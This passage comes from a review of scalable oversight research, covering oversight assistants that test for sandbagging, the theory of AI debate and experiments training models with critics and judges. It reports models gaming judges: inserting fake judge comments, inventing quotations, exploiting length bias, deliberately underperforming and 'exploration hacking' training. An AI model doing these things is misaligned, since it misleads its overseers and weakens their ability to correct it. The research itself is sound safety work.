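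DeepSeekMath-V2 is strong evidence that a model can surpass the best human contestants by learning from trained judges, with no answer key or formal proof checker. It is weaker evidence about tasks whose outputs experts cannot judge, because the mathematicians who supplied the labels could recognise a correct proof. They also agree on what makes a proof valid. Doctors or business strategists would probably score less consistently, and a verifier trained on their scores would inherit the disagreement.

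DeepSeek's system also differs from recursive reward modelling because the models' scores go straight into the reward, whereas the official in the flood example makes every final judgement herself, with help. People only provide the early labels and check samples, which makes training much cheaper but leaves fewer people able to notice if the judges make mistakes.

### Assistants that run experiments

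A helper can also examine the model that produced an output. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train an "oversight assistant" that answers questions about another model's behaviour. A developer might ask whether the model is *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing worse when it believes it is being evaluated.

The assistant would turn this question into a short program. In Steinhardt's example, the program generates 20 tasks and gives each one to the model twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. Another model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10. If the replies to the unlabelled tasks average more than 1.5 points higher, the program reports sandbagging. The developer can run the program and read the replies.

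Transluce plans to train the assistant on a large collection of such programs and their results, so that it learns to predict how the other model behaves. The assistant would then practise harder searches, such as finding the kinds of task on which sandbagging occurs, and running the programs would provide the rewards. Finally, it would learn to translate plain-English questions into programs.

Steinhardt argues that this training data can never be wrong, because anyone can run the program to get the true result. That is correct about the program's output, but the output may not correctly answer the developer's question. In the sandbagging example, the result depends on a model's ratings of skill. If that model can't distinguish subtly weakened work from good work, the program will run without errors and report no sandbagging. The plan therefore still needs a judge that can recognise good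 work, at least when a question about behaviour depends on the quality of the replies.

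## How debate is meant to let a weak judge decide

A critique can be as misleading as the work it attacks, and a judge who can't check the work may not be able to check the critique either. Debate deals with this by having another model and the critic answer each other until they disagree about something simple enough for the judge to settle.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate between two models. Both see the same question, and each chooses its own answer, which may match the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the transcript and picks the model that gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, so each model gains by exposing flaws in the other's case. After training, a user needs only the opening answer, because the model should open with the answer it can best defend.

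In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge learns about the passport problem and the express service because each fact helps the model that mentions it.

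The debate follows a single line of argument and leaves out Bali's beaches and Alaska's summers. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has conceded that Bali is better than Alaska. A judge should also rule against a model that loses one point, even if its other points sounded convincing. Human debaters don't usually follow this rule, but without it a short debate couldn't represent all the arguments the models might have made.

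Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this claim as something to test by experiment. If it holds, a model does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can.

### Narrowing a claim to one step

Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers to show how a debate can shrink a large claim. Suppose the judge can check whether one number is prime but has no time to check a thousand. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, but Alice says there are 169 because she counts 899 as a prime. At each step she must split her count into two halves, and Bob picks the half he disputes.

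| Alice's disputed claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 169 primes from 1 to 1,000 | 95 up to 500, and 74 above | 501 to 1,000 |
| 74 primes from 501 to 1,000 | 37 up to 750, and 37 above | 751 to 1,000 |
| 37 primes from 751 to 1,000 | 18 up to 875, and 19 above | 876 to 1,000 |

After at most ten splits, the only number left is 899. The judge finds that it equals 29 × 31, and Alice loses. The judge has done a few additions and checked one number. For the primes up to a million, twenty splits would be enough.

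If Alice had said 168 and split her count truthfully, both halves would have been correct. Whichever half Bob disputed, he would have ended up denying a true statement about a single number. Alice therefore does best by giving the right count at the start.

### What a limited judge could decide

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, can be used to measure how far debate expands the range of questions a judge can decide. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows like a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square, instead of doubling with every added symbol.

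A program that works alone can answer only the questions it can solve in that time. If a model proposes a solution and the program checks it, the program can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If another model may object, the program can settle whether there is a proposal that survives every objection. Each further exchange adds a layer:

there is an opening such that, for every reply, there is an answer such that, for every further reply, … the judge accepts

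When the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question and both debaters play perfectly, the program can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves. Researchers believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

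The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies a fixed rule without error. In the prime example, Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, so he must be able to count the primes himself. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve all of PSPACE. The result shows that debate can settle questions the judge couldn't answer alone, if the debaters are strong enough and the judge is reliable on small steps.

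The judge's time could still be a limit. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, therefore ask how little of a debate the judge has to read. They call the smallest sufficient number of bits the *Debate Query Complexity* of a problem. In their method, Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob named, Alice's result for that step, and the two values she calculated it from:

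bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

For a computation of a million steps, this comes to 23 bits. Twenty of them only locate the disputed step, so the judge makes a single judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every problem that a debate with an efficient judge can decide, the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs around 20 queries for a million-bit question, however hard the problem is. But by their own formulas, 20 is the minimum for a question whose answer depends on every bit. If checking the original debate would take a trillion steps, the judge would read up to 43 bits, which is still very little. The proof again gives the debaters unlimited computing power, and the researchers leave open whether the savings hold when that power is limited, as it is for real models.

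### Flaws that neither debater can find

Limited debaters face the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can make a long argument containing an error that neither side has the resources to find.

Suppose Alice argues that a company can pay its debts. She gives a value for each of its 1,000 subsidiaries and shows that the values add up to exactly what the company owes. Checking one valuation takes an auditor a month. Bob knows from missed payments that the company is in trouble, so at least one valuation must be too high, but he doesn't know which. Alice may not know either. If Bob picks one at random to check, he has perhaps a one in 1,000 chance of finding the error, and if he misses it, the judge is left with an argument in which nobody has found a mistake.

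The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments. A healthy company's accounts may also rest on 1,000 valuations, and an honest Alice would have no shorter way to defend them. The judge would reject true claims by always siding with Bob in such cases, and would accept false ones by always siding with Alice.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, gave a partial answer. They assume that people can write down a procedure for answering the question and that both debaters are able to carry it out in full. One debater, Alice, works through the procedure while the other, Bob, checks each step and stops her at the first one he disputes. The judge examines only that step. The paper calls the method *doubly efficient* because it limits the debaters' work as well as the judge's.

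Some steps may depend on human judgement, and people don't always give the same answer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe how the protocol handles this. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. The two models then jointly draw a random number to decide which answer the debate continues with, so neither can choose the answer that suits it. If Bob disputes Alice's probability, the judge collects many human answers to that question and compares the share of yes answers with her figure.

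When Alice's claim is true, she can win at least two thirds of the time by following the procedure honestly, whatever Bob does. The side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward, even with limited computing power. The number of human answers needed depends on how strongly small changes in people's judgements affect the final result, not on how many steps the procedure has. But the constants in the proof are so large that a disputed step would take over 19 million answers, even if the final probability moves no more than the judgements do. A practical version would have to use far fewer answers, which means giving up the formal guarantee unless someone finds a tighter proof.

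This method excludes obfuscated arguments. In the company example, both models would have to audit all 1,000 subsidiaries, after which Bob could name the bad valuation. The method doesn't help when a full audit is infeasible.

### Arguments that can survive a few errors

The same three researchers proposed a method for such cases in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and argues that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

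Bob no longer has to find the bad valuation. He can give every valuation a 99.9% chance of being sound. If errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are sound is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so Alice has not shown that the company can pay. To win, she needs a valuation for which Bob's estimate is clearly wrong. She can't tell the bad valuation from the good ones any better than he can, and for the good ones his estimate is almost exactly right.

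Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. Even if all 1,000 valuations are sound, he can give each one a probability of 99.9%, and she can't show that any single estimate is far off. The researchers therefore require an honest argument to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion. Without this condition, a true claim may fail to win, but an honest Bob can still defeat a false one.

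*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) made the requirement part of the rules. In its example, Alice defends a statistical assumption by saying that most published papers on the subject support it. Bob may object that her argument could fail if a few subclaims were wrong, and if he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of her subclaims at random for closer examination.

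The table shows why an argument is easier to check when its conclusion can hold even if some subclaims are false. It gives the minimum number of false subclaims in Alice's argument if her conclusion is wrong.

| Alice's argument | False subclaims | Chance that one random check hits a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the assumption | at least 17 | at least 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | at least 1 | at least 2% |
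| All 1,000 valuations are sound | at least 1 | at least 0.1% |

Li and colleagues measure this property with *fractional block sensitivity*, a number from complexity theory written ρ. Bob weights the subclaims so that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that makes this possible. If Bob uses such a weighting and picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ whenever errors have reversed the conclusion. For the argument in which 66 of 99 papers agree, ρ is about 4, and for the company's accounts it is 1,000.

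A subclaim such as "this paper is correct" may itself be too hard to judge, so Alice has to break it down in the same way. After d rounds, the judge rules on one simple claim, and

chance of catching a false argument ≥ 1/ρᵈ

With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. About 300 debates would catch it 99% of the time, with one ruling by the judge in each. To examine every subclaim, the judge would have to make 99³, or 970,299, rulings.

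Bob needs to understand how the subclaims combine to support the conclusion, but not which of them are false. The guarantee also holds for each individual question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the strategy that defeats a dishonest Alice may depend on how she cheats, which Li and colleagues expect to make training less stable.

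They also prove that no other method can do much better. If the only way to learn what a person would decide is to ask, any method needs on the order of ρᵈ questions. Getting below that would require knowing more about how human judgement works.

This limit rules out some sound arguments as well as dubious accounts. A mathematical proof fails if any step fails, so its ρ equals the number of steps. Repeatedly cutting the proof in half doesn't help, because ten rounds with a ρ of 2 still give 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Li and colleagues reply that people should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. That seems right for a business strategy or a reading of the medical literature, but it is less convincing for proofs, whose steps are not fuzzy. Debaters that can check every step can use doubly-efficient debate instead.

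### When the judge gets the last step wrong

All these methods end with a person ruling on something simple, and their guarantees depend on that ruling being right. Suppose the judge in the prime example is right about 99% of numbers but always mistakes 899 for a prime because it has no small factors. Alice can then win every time by claiming 169 primes. Bob correctly leads the debate to 899, but the judge rules for Alice.

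If Alice honestly says 168, Bob can win by steering the debate to 899 and claiming that she left out a prime. Training would teach both models to treat 899 as a prime. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't prevent this, because the debaters choose which question the judge finally answers. If the judge instead made random mistakes on 1% of numbers, a lie about a single number would succeed only 1% of the time.

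Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, gave a talk in February 2026 called *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* In it, he sketched an analysis in which debaters exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots. He and his colleagues Kristin Witte and Elif Akata followed it in June with a paper on "judge hacking" in recursive debates.

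His partial remedy is a jury. It helps when jurors make different mistakes, but it can make a shared mistake more likely. If each of 101 jurors independently has a 60% chance of mistaking 899 for a prime, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

Irving and colleagues also worried in 2018 that a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat, because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suspected that debate works above some level of judgement, but didn't know whether people reach it. Style may also matter, since Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative rhetoric swayed people judging debates about detective stories.

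Another approach is to design the rules to allow for the judge's mistakes. In the post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving describes a debate in which Bob may overwrite the judge's answers to a small fraction of possible questions. A dishonest Alice can no longer win by relying on one rare mistake, such as the ruling on 899, because Bob would overwrite it. But Bob could also defeat an honest count by overwriting a correct ruling on 997. Alice can win only with an argument that survives any such change, so this protection, like stability, favours conclusions with plenty of independent support. It also works only if the judge's errors are rare across the questions that might come up, and experiments would have to establish that.

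Holland and colleagues show that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can use its choice among honest, winning arguments to convey information unrelated to the question.

### What a safety case based on debate needs

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl and colleagues ask what a developer would have to establish to base such an argument on debate. Good human judgements are only one of the requirements.

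The developer also needs a debate method that obfuscated arguments can't defeat. Buhl and colleagues based their sketch on prover-estimator debate, which was about to be published. That method returns no answer when an honest argument isn't stable. This is safe, but a model that often gives no answer may lose out to a less cautious one.

Training must also *converge*, which means bringing the models close to the best strategies in the game. The proofs establish what those strategies are, but not whether training finds them. Irving and colleagues describe one way training could fail to converge. Two models learn to be honest and, with no dishonest opponents to train against, lose the ability to expose a lie. A dishonest strategy that reappears by chance then wins, and training reinforces it.

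Convergence in turn depends on exploration, since training can reward only the arguments that a model tries. Suppose Alice and Bob both get used to not pointing out each other's worst errors. Bob would win more debates if he pointed them out, so this is not a stable outcome of the game, but training can't reward him for doing so if he never tries. A capable model might even avoid certain arguments deliberately to keep training from changing its behaviour, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues treat this as a major gap. A developer could look for it by testing whether either debater would gain much from strategies it hasn't been using, but nobody yet has a reliable way to rule it out.

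Even if all these conditions hold, they show only that training rewards the right answers. A model could still learn to give right answers during training and behave differently afterwards. In a post introducing the safety case, its authors propose to keep training the model while people use it, so that bad behaviour earns a low reward soon after it appears. They claim this is enough only in low-stakes settings, where no single mistake does serious harm before training can correct it.

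## What experiments with debate have found

The theory of debate assumes that both models play well and that the judge correctly answers the small question the debate ends on. Experiments show how real models and judges behave. Nearly all use questions with known answers, so that researchers can tell when the judge is wrong. Some measure whether a judge gives better verdicts after reading a debate. Others train a model on the verdicts and measure whether the model gets better at the task.

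Before 2025, debate helped mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that only they could read. With debates, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. In *consultancy*, where a single model argues for an answer unopposed, the figures were 78% and 54%. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a small model to win such debates, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Rebuttals seemed to matter little, since the judge was almost as accurate when it read two cases written independently (75%) as when it read a debate (77%). Debate did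 less well when no text was hidden from the judge. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a DeepMind team got no positive results on two tests of scientific and general knowledge.

### Training a policy with a critic

The best evidence that debate can improve a trained policy comes from Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the policy and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, frozen throughout training, as the judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students.

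The policy played both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution to a problem, and the critic read it and wrote a short critique. Both could reason privately before writing. The judge then read the solution and critique and cast eight votes on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share r of votes it won, and the critic's was 1 − r. After training, a developer would keep only the solver's first answer.

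Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a solo run, in which the judge saw no critique, and with a run that used the true answers as the reward. In the other runs they used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

| | Accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Policy trained with the judge alone, at its peak | 72.6% |
| Policy trained with debate, at its peak | 74.7% |
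| Policy trained on true answers, at its peak | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the solo run and the run with true answers. The policy finished 8 points ahead of its judge, but it gained 6 of those points without a critic.

The 45% is quite uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single run, and the 95% interval for that run's accuracy starts at 75.9%. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% chance that debate's peak is really higher than the solo run's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

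### What happened after the peak

The solo run's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the 2-point gain, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

In the solo run, the policy learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them, and by 60% nearly all did. It also learned to write in an authoritative tone and to declare that a problem was flawed. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

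To measure the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It is closely related to J, the difference between the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts:

MCC = J × √[ c(1 − c) / (a(1 − a)) ]

Here c is the share of answers that are correct and a is the share the judge accepts. The MCC fell steadily in the solo run but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

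Some of this stability may come from slower training, which would delay reward hacking even if the critic had no effect. The debate runs used a quarter of the solo run's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training explains the higher peak less clearly.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues trained the policy on only a fifth of the problems. This hurt performance on new problems much more when the reward came from true answers than when it came from the judge. They conclude that tricks for persuading a judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. This may be because a judge has the same weakness on every problem, whereas each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect the policy's behaviour on many others.

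### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long arguments. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer, it won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic in proportion to any excess. Training was stable at all three limits, with similar peak accuracy.

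Even with the limit, the critic did not review solutions honestly. It often pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. It used bold and capital letters and claimed that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It ended up behaving the same way whether its instructions were to confirm correct solutions or to argue against them, because winning earned it more reward.

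Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of the facts. They accept that it may lie, as long as the solver's first answer becomes more accurate. This makes sense if a developer discards the critic after training, but the lies can still do harm, because a judge that can't trust the critic may ignore a real error. A critic limited to 150 words may also not have room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect training with debate to lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

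### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

A weaker judge depends more on the debaters. Kenton and colleagues turned off their judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. In the solo run, the policy quickly learned to exploit this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy was nearly as high as in ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The stronger judge gained nothing from the extra round.

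The arguments got worse. Without a reply from the solver, the critic invented quotations and falsely said that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, it used capital letters and accusations too. Letting the solver reply still improved the judge's verdicts, so a debate can be useful for training even when much of it is bluster.

In another experiment, researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But wrong answers received less reward, and the solver soon learned to ignore the instruction. It reached about the same peak accuracy as before, with and without a critic. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a model with a learned tendency to deceive might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

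They also tested whether the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than its arguments to the judge showed. It learned to label solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for matching the true answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. Either way, a better critic alone might not bring debate much closer to the ceiling.

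Two other ways of helping the judge did worse than the solo run. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking. Asking the solver to write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and performance then fell quickly.

All of these experiments used mathematics problems with a single final answer. The results may look better than they would in other fields, because the judge can at least check a calculation. But the judge's job is also harder in one respect, since a solution with a faulty step may still reach the right number. Even after finding the fault, the judge may have to work out the answer itself, whereas in theory it should only have to rule on a small disputed step. The judge and policy also came from the same family of models, so the gap between them may be unlike the gap between a person and a much more capable model.

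### When the critic wins and accuracy still rises

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which accuracy rose even though the critic increasingly misled the judge. That experiment also used mathematics problems, with Qwen3-30B as the policy and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The policy's final accuracy was between that of a policy trained without a critic and one trained on true answers. Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic first agreed with a solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

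A policy can still learn from such a judge as long as J stays positive. For example, if the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 4% of wrong ones, J is 0.06, and training makes right solutions more likely, though slowly.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes partly to the difficulty of the tasks. The other experiment used easier problems, most of which its policy could solve from the start, so the researchers had to limit the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a policy that still had to learn both to solve and to criticise.

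The length of the critiques probably mattered too. The other experiment allowed critiques of up to 768 tokens, several times the longest that Kenton and colleagues allowed. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, their critics also came to dominate the game, so in both experiments an unrestricted critic learned to mislead a weak judge. But the solver's accuracy collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' early runs, while in the other experiment it kept rising, though the published results come from a single random seed.

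### Imitating training by choosing among samples

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment compared debate formats using a cheaper method, *best-of-n* sampling, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Raising n optimizes the answers more strongly for the judge's score, much as further training would.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the resulting debates. The researchers could then calculate the effect of choosing among any number of samples without generating new ones. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance that best-of-n picks the one with rank k is

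(k / N)ⁿ − ((k − 1) / N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and an n of 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% if the choice were random. The calculation is the same for critics, except that they select the critique that lowers the solver's score most. The whole procedure costs about $500 per question.

On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, because the judge scored some wrong programs above right ones. Adding a critic reversed this effect. Letting the solver reply to the critic improved accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Debate also helped more than giving the solver more time to think on the first two tasks, but less on proofs.

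Choosing the most damaging critique rather than a random one made almost no difference to accuracy. This fits poorly with the theory that debate works because the critic gets better at finding flaws as the solver gets better at hiding them. If one ordinary critique provides nearly all the benefit, a developer could skip training the critic and avoid the tricks it might learn.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, got results similar to or worse than the solo run when they used a fixed critic instead of training one alongside the solver. The findings probably differ because best-of-n chooses only among solutions that the original model already writes. During training, the solver can move far from its starting point and develop tricks that a fixed critic has never encountered. *RLAC* reports a similar effect with code, where a fixed critic caught fewer bugs as the model writing the code adapted.

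Arcadia Alignment acknowledge that best-of-n can't show whether a trick spreads from one question to another. Their main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the debaters had no private reasoning, so the critic sometimes listed several false flaws before finding a real one. They suggest that optimising the critic might start to help on harder questions or with stronger optimisation than they applied.

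### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, a prover splits a claim into subclaims and an estimator says how likely each one is to be true. Under the method's formal guarantees, the prover should nearly always give the right answer if training finds the best strategies and the arguments are stable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* adds that a developer could tell whether training had succeeded by checking the prover's average payoff, without knowing any true answers.

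Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such a system on reading-comprehension questions. They started with copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and later tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct and ended with a stronger model ruling on a simple subclaim. They trained the estimator to reduce its squared error:

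error = (truth − estimated probability)²

where the truth is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. An estimator that always says 50% has an error of 0.25.

Neither model clearly learned its role. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover barely changed from its starting point, and its average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator's probabilities were close to 50%.

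Guan and Hou conclude that even when a game has the right incentives, models may be unable to learn the right strategies by ordinary training. That is possible, but their experiment can't distinguish this problem from the weakness of the models, because a prover that can't write relevant subclaims isn't playing the game the theory describes. They also used short debates and didn't directly measure obfuscated arguments, the problem this method aims to solve. Training their largest model for 120 rounds took four days, so a fairer test will need much more computing power.

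### When a critic helps an untrained judge

Before training a model with debate, a developer can test whether a critic improves the judge's verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model wrote an answer and defended it, and a copy of the same model decided whether to agree or disagree. A weaker judge then labelled the answer right or wrong. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge saw only the defence.

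The judges were scored by *macro-F1*. For each label, F1 combines the share of true cases the judge finds with the share of its uses of that label that are correct, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two labels. If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

The table shows how debate changed this score, in percentage points. It also shows how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

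| Debater and judge | Task | Checked the answer, consultancy | Checked the answer, debate | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 99% | 98% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 88% | 91% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 100% | 100% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 82% | 31% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 67% | 53% | −0.2 |

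Debate clearly helped the first three pairs. Their judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than without debate, and rejected right answers about as often. For the first pair, the gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The last two pairs in the table met neither condition. Their critics were no better than their judges at classifying answers, and their judges did much less checking once they had a critic. Because both conditions failed together, these five pairs can't show whether either one alone would be enough.

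In all five pairs, the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, so the principle that checking is easier than doing didn't predict where debate would help. Whether debate helped depended on whether the critic was better at checking than the judge was.

An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics problems and found a benefit in five of eight combinations of models and task. The new results also show that the measured benefit depends on what debate is compared with. With the gpt-oss models, the judge's macro-F1 on mathematics rose from 0.682 with a one-sided defence of the solution to 0.746 with debate. But the judge scored 0.750 when it read the solution alone, so the critic mostly undid the harm that the defence had caused. For training, the solution alone is often the fairer comparison, because an ordinary model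 judge sees no separate defence. The gains on logic puzzles, and the larger Qwen pair's gains on code, remain under this comparison.

Even the judges that benefited were not very independent of the critic. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's *recall*, the share of cases it labels correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the gap. Elasky and colleagues still suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges agreeing with a better-informed critic. Trusting the critic can work when it is cooperative, but a critic trained to win would learn to exploit that trust.

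Julian Michael, who has worked on several debate experiments, objected that Elasky and colleagues' method was closer to a grader with an assistant than to debate, because the critic was free to agree. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format isn't adversarial and want to test both adversarial and non-adversarial formats under training. Michael also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate just because consultancy makes judges say "right" more often. Elasky and colleagues repeated the analysis with J, a score that is zero for any judge that guesses, and all five gains remained. In the larger Qwen pair, J rose by about 0.29 on code and 0.13 on mathematics.

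Rebuttals made no measurable difference to these judges, so a developer who only needs better labels could stop after one critique and save money. It is less clear whether one critique is enough for training, because Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge did benefit from an extra round.

### People as judges

People and models may respond differently to debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) divided 507 people among five conditions. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as "mirror life", then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

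Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, while it changed from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who talked to a single consultant. These results suggest that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the gain may also have come from people losing confidence in a wrong belief, since accuracy would rise from 41.3% to about 50% if everyone switched to guessing.

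Carro and colleagues found that combining people's votes, with more weight given to confident ones, raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate did not help. People who reported at least 75% confidence after a debate were right 74% of the time, so a developer could keep these verdicts and send the rest for further review.

The results for model judges were mixed. When the researchers gave them no starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, while most people did not. This would also explain why the early experiments with hidden stories went so well.

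Using panels of models as judges did not reliably solve the problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate and had to agree on a verdict, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of identical models that did not have to agree, a lone dissenter gave in more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so discussion among copies of a model may reinforce a mistake they share. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

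Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so one always had to defend a false statement. In debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, both models may argue for the true statement. Carro and colleagues also did not train the debaters to persuade, so their results show how people respond to an ordinary model arguing for a falsehood. A model trained for thousands of steps to win debates might be much more convincing.

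### Testing a debate before and during training

These experiments suggest a way to decide whether to use debate. A developer first has experts audit several hundred of the policy's answers, as for any estimate of J.

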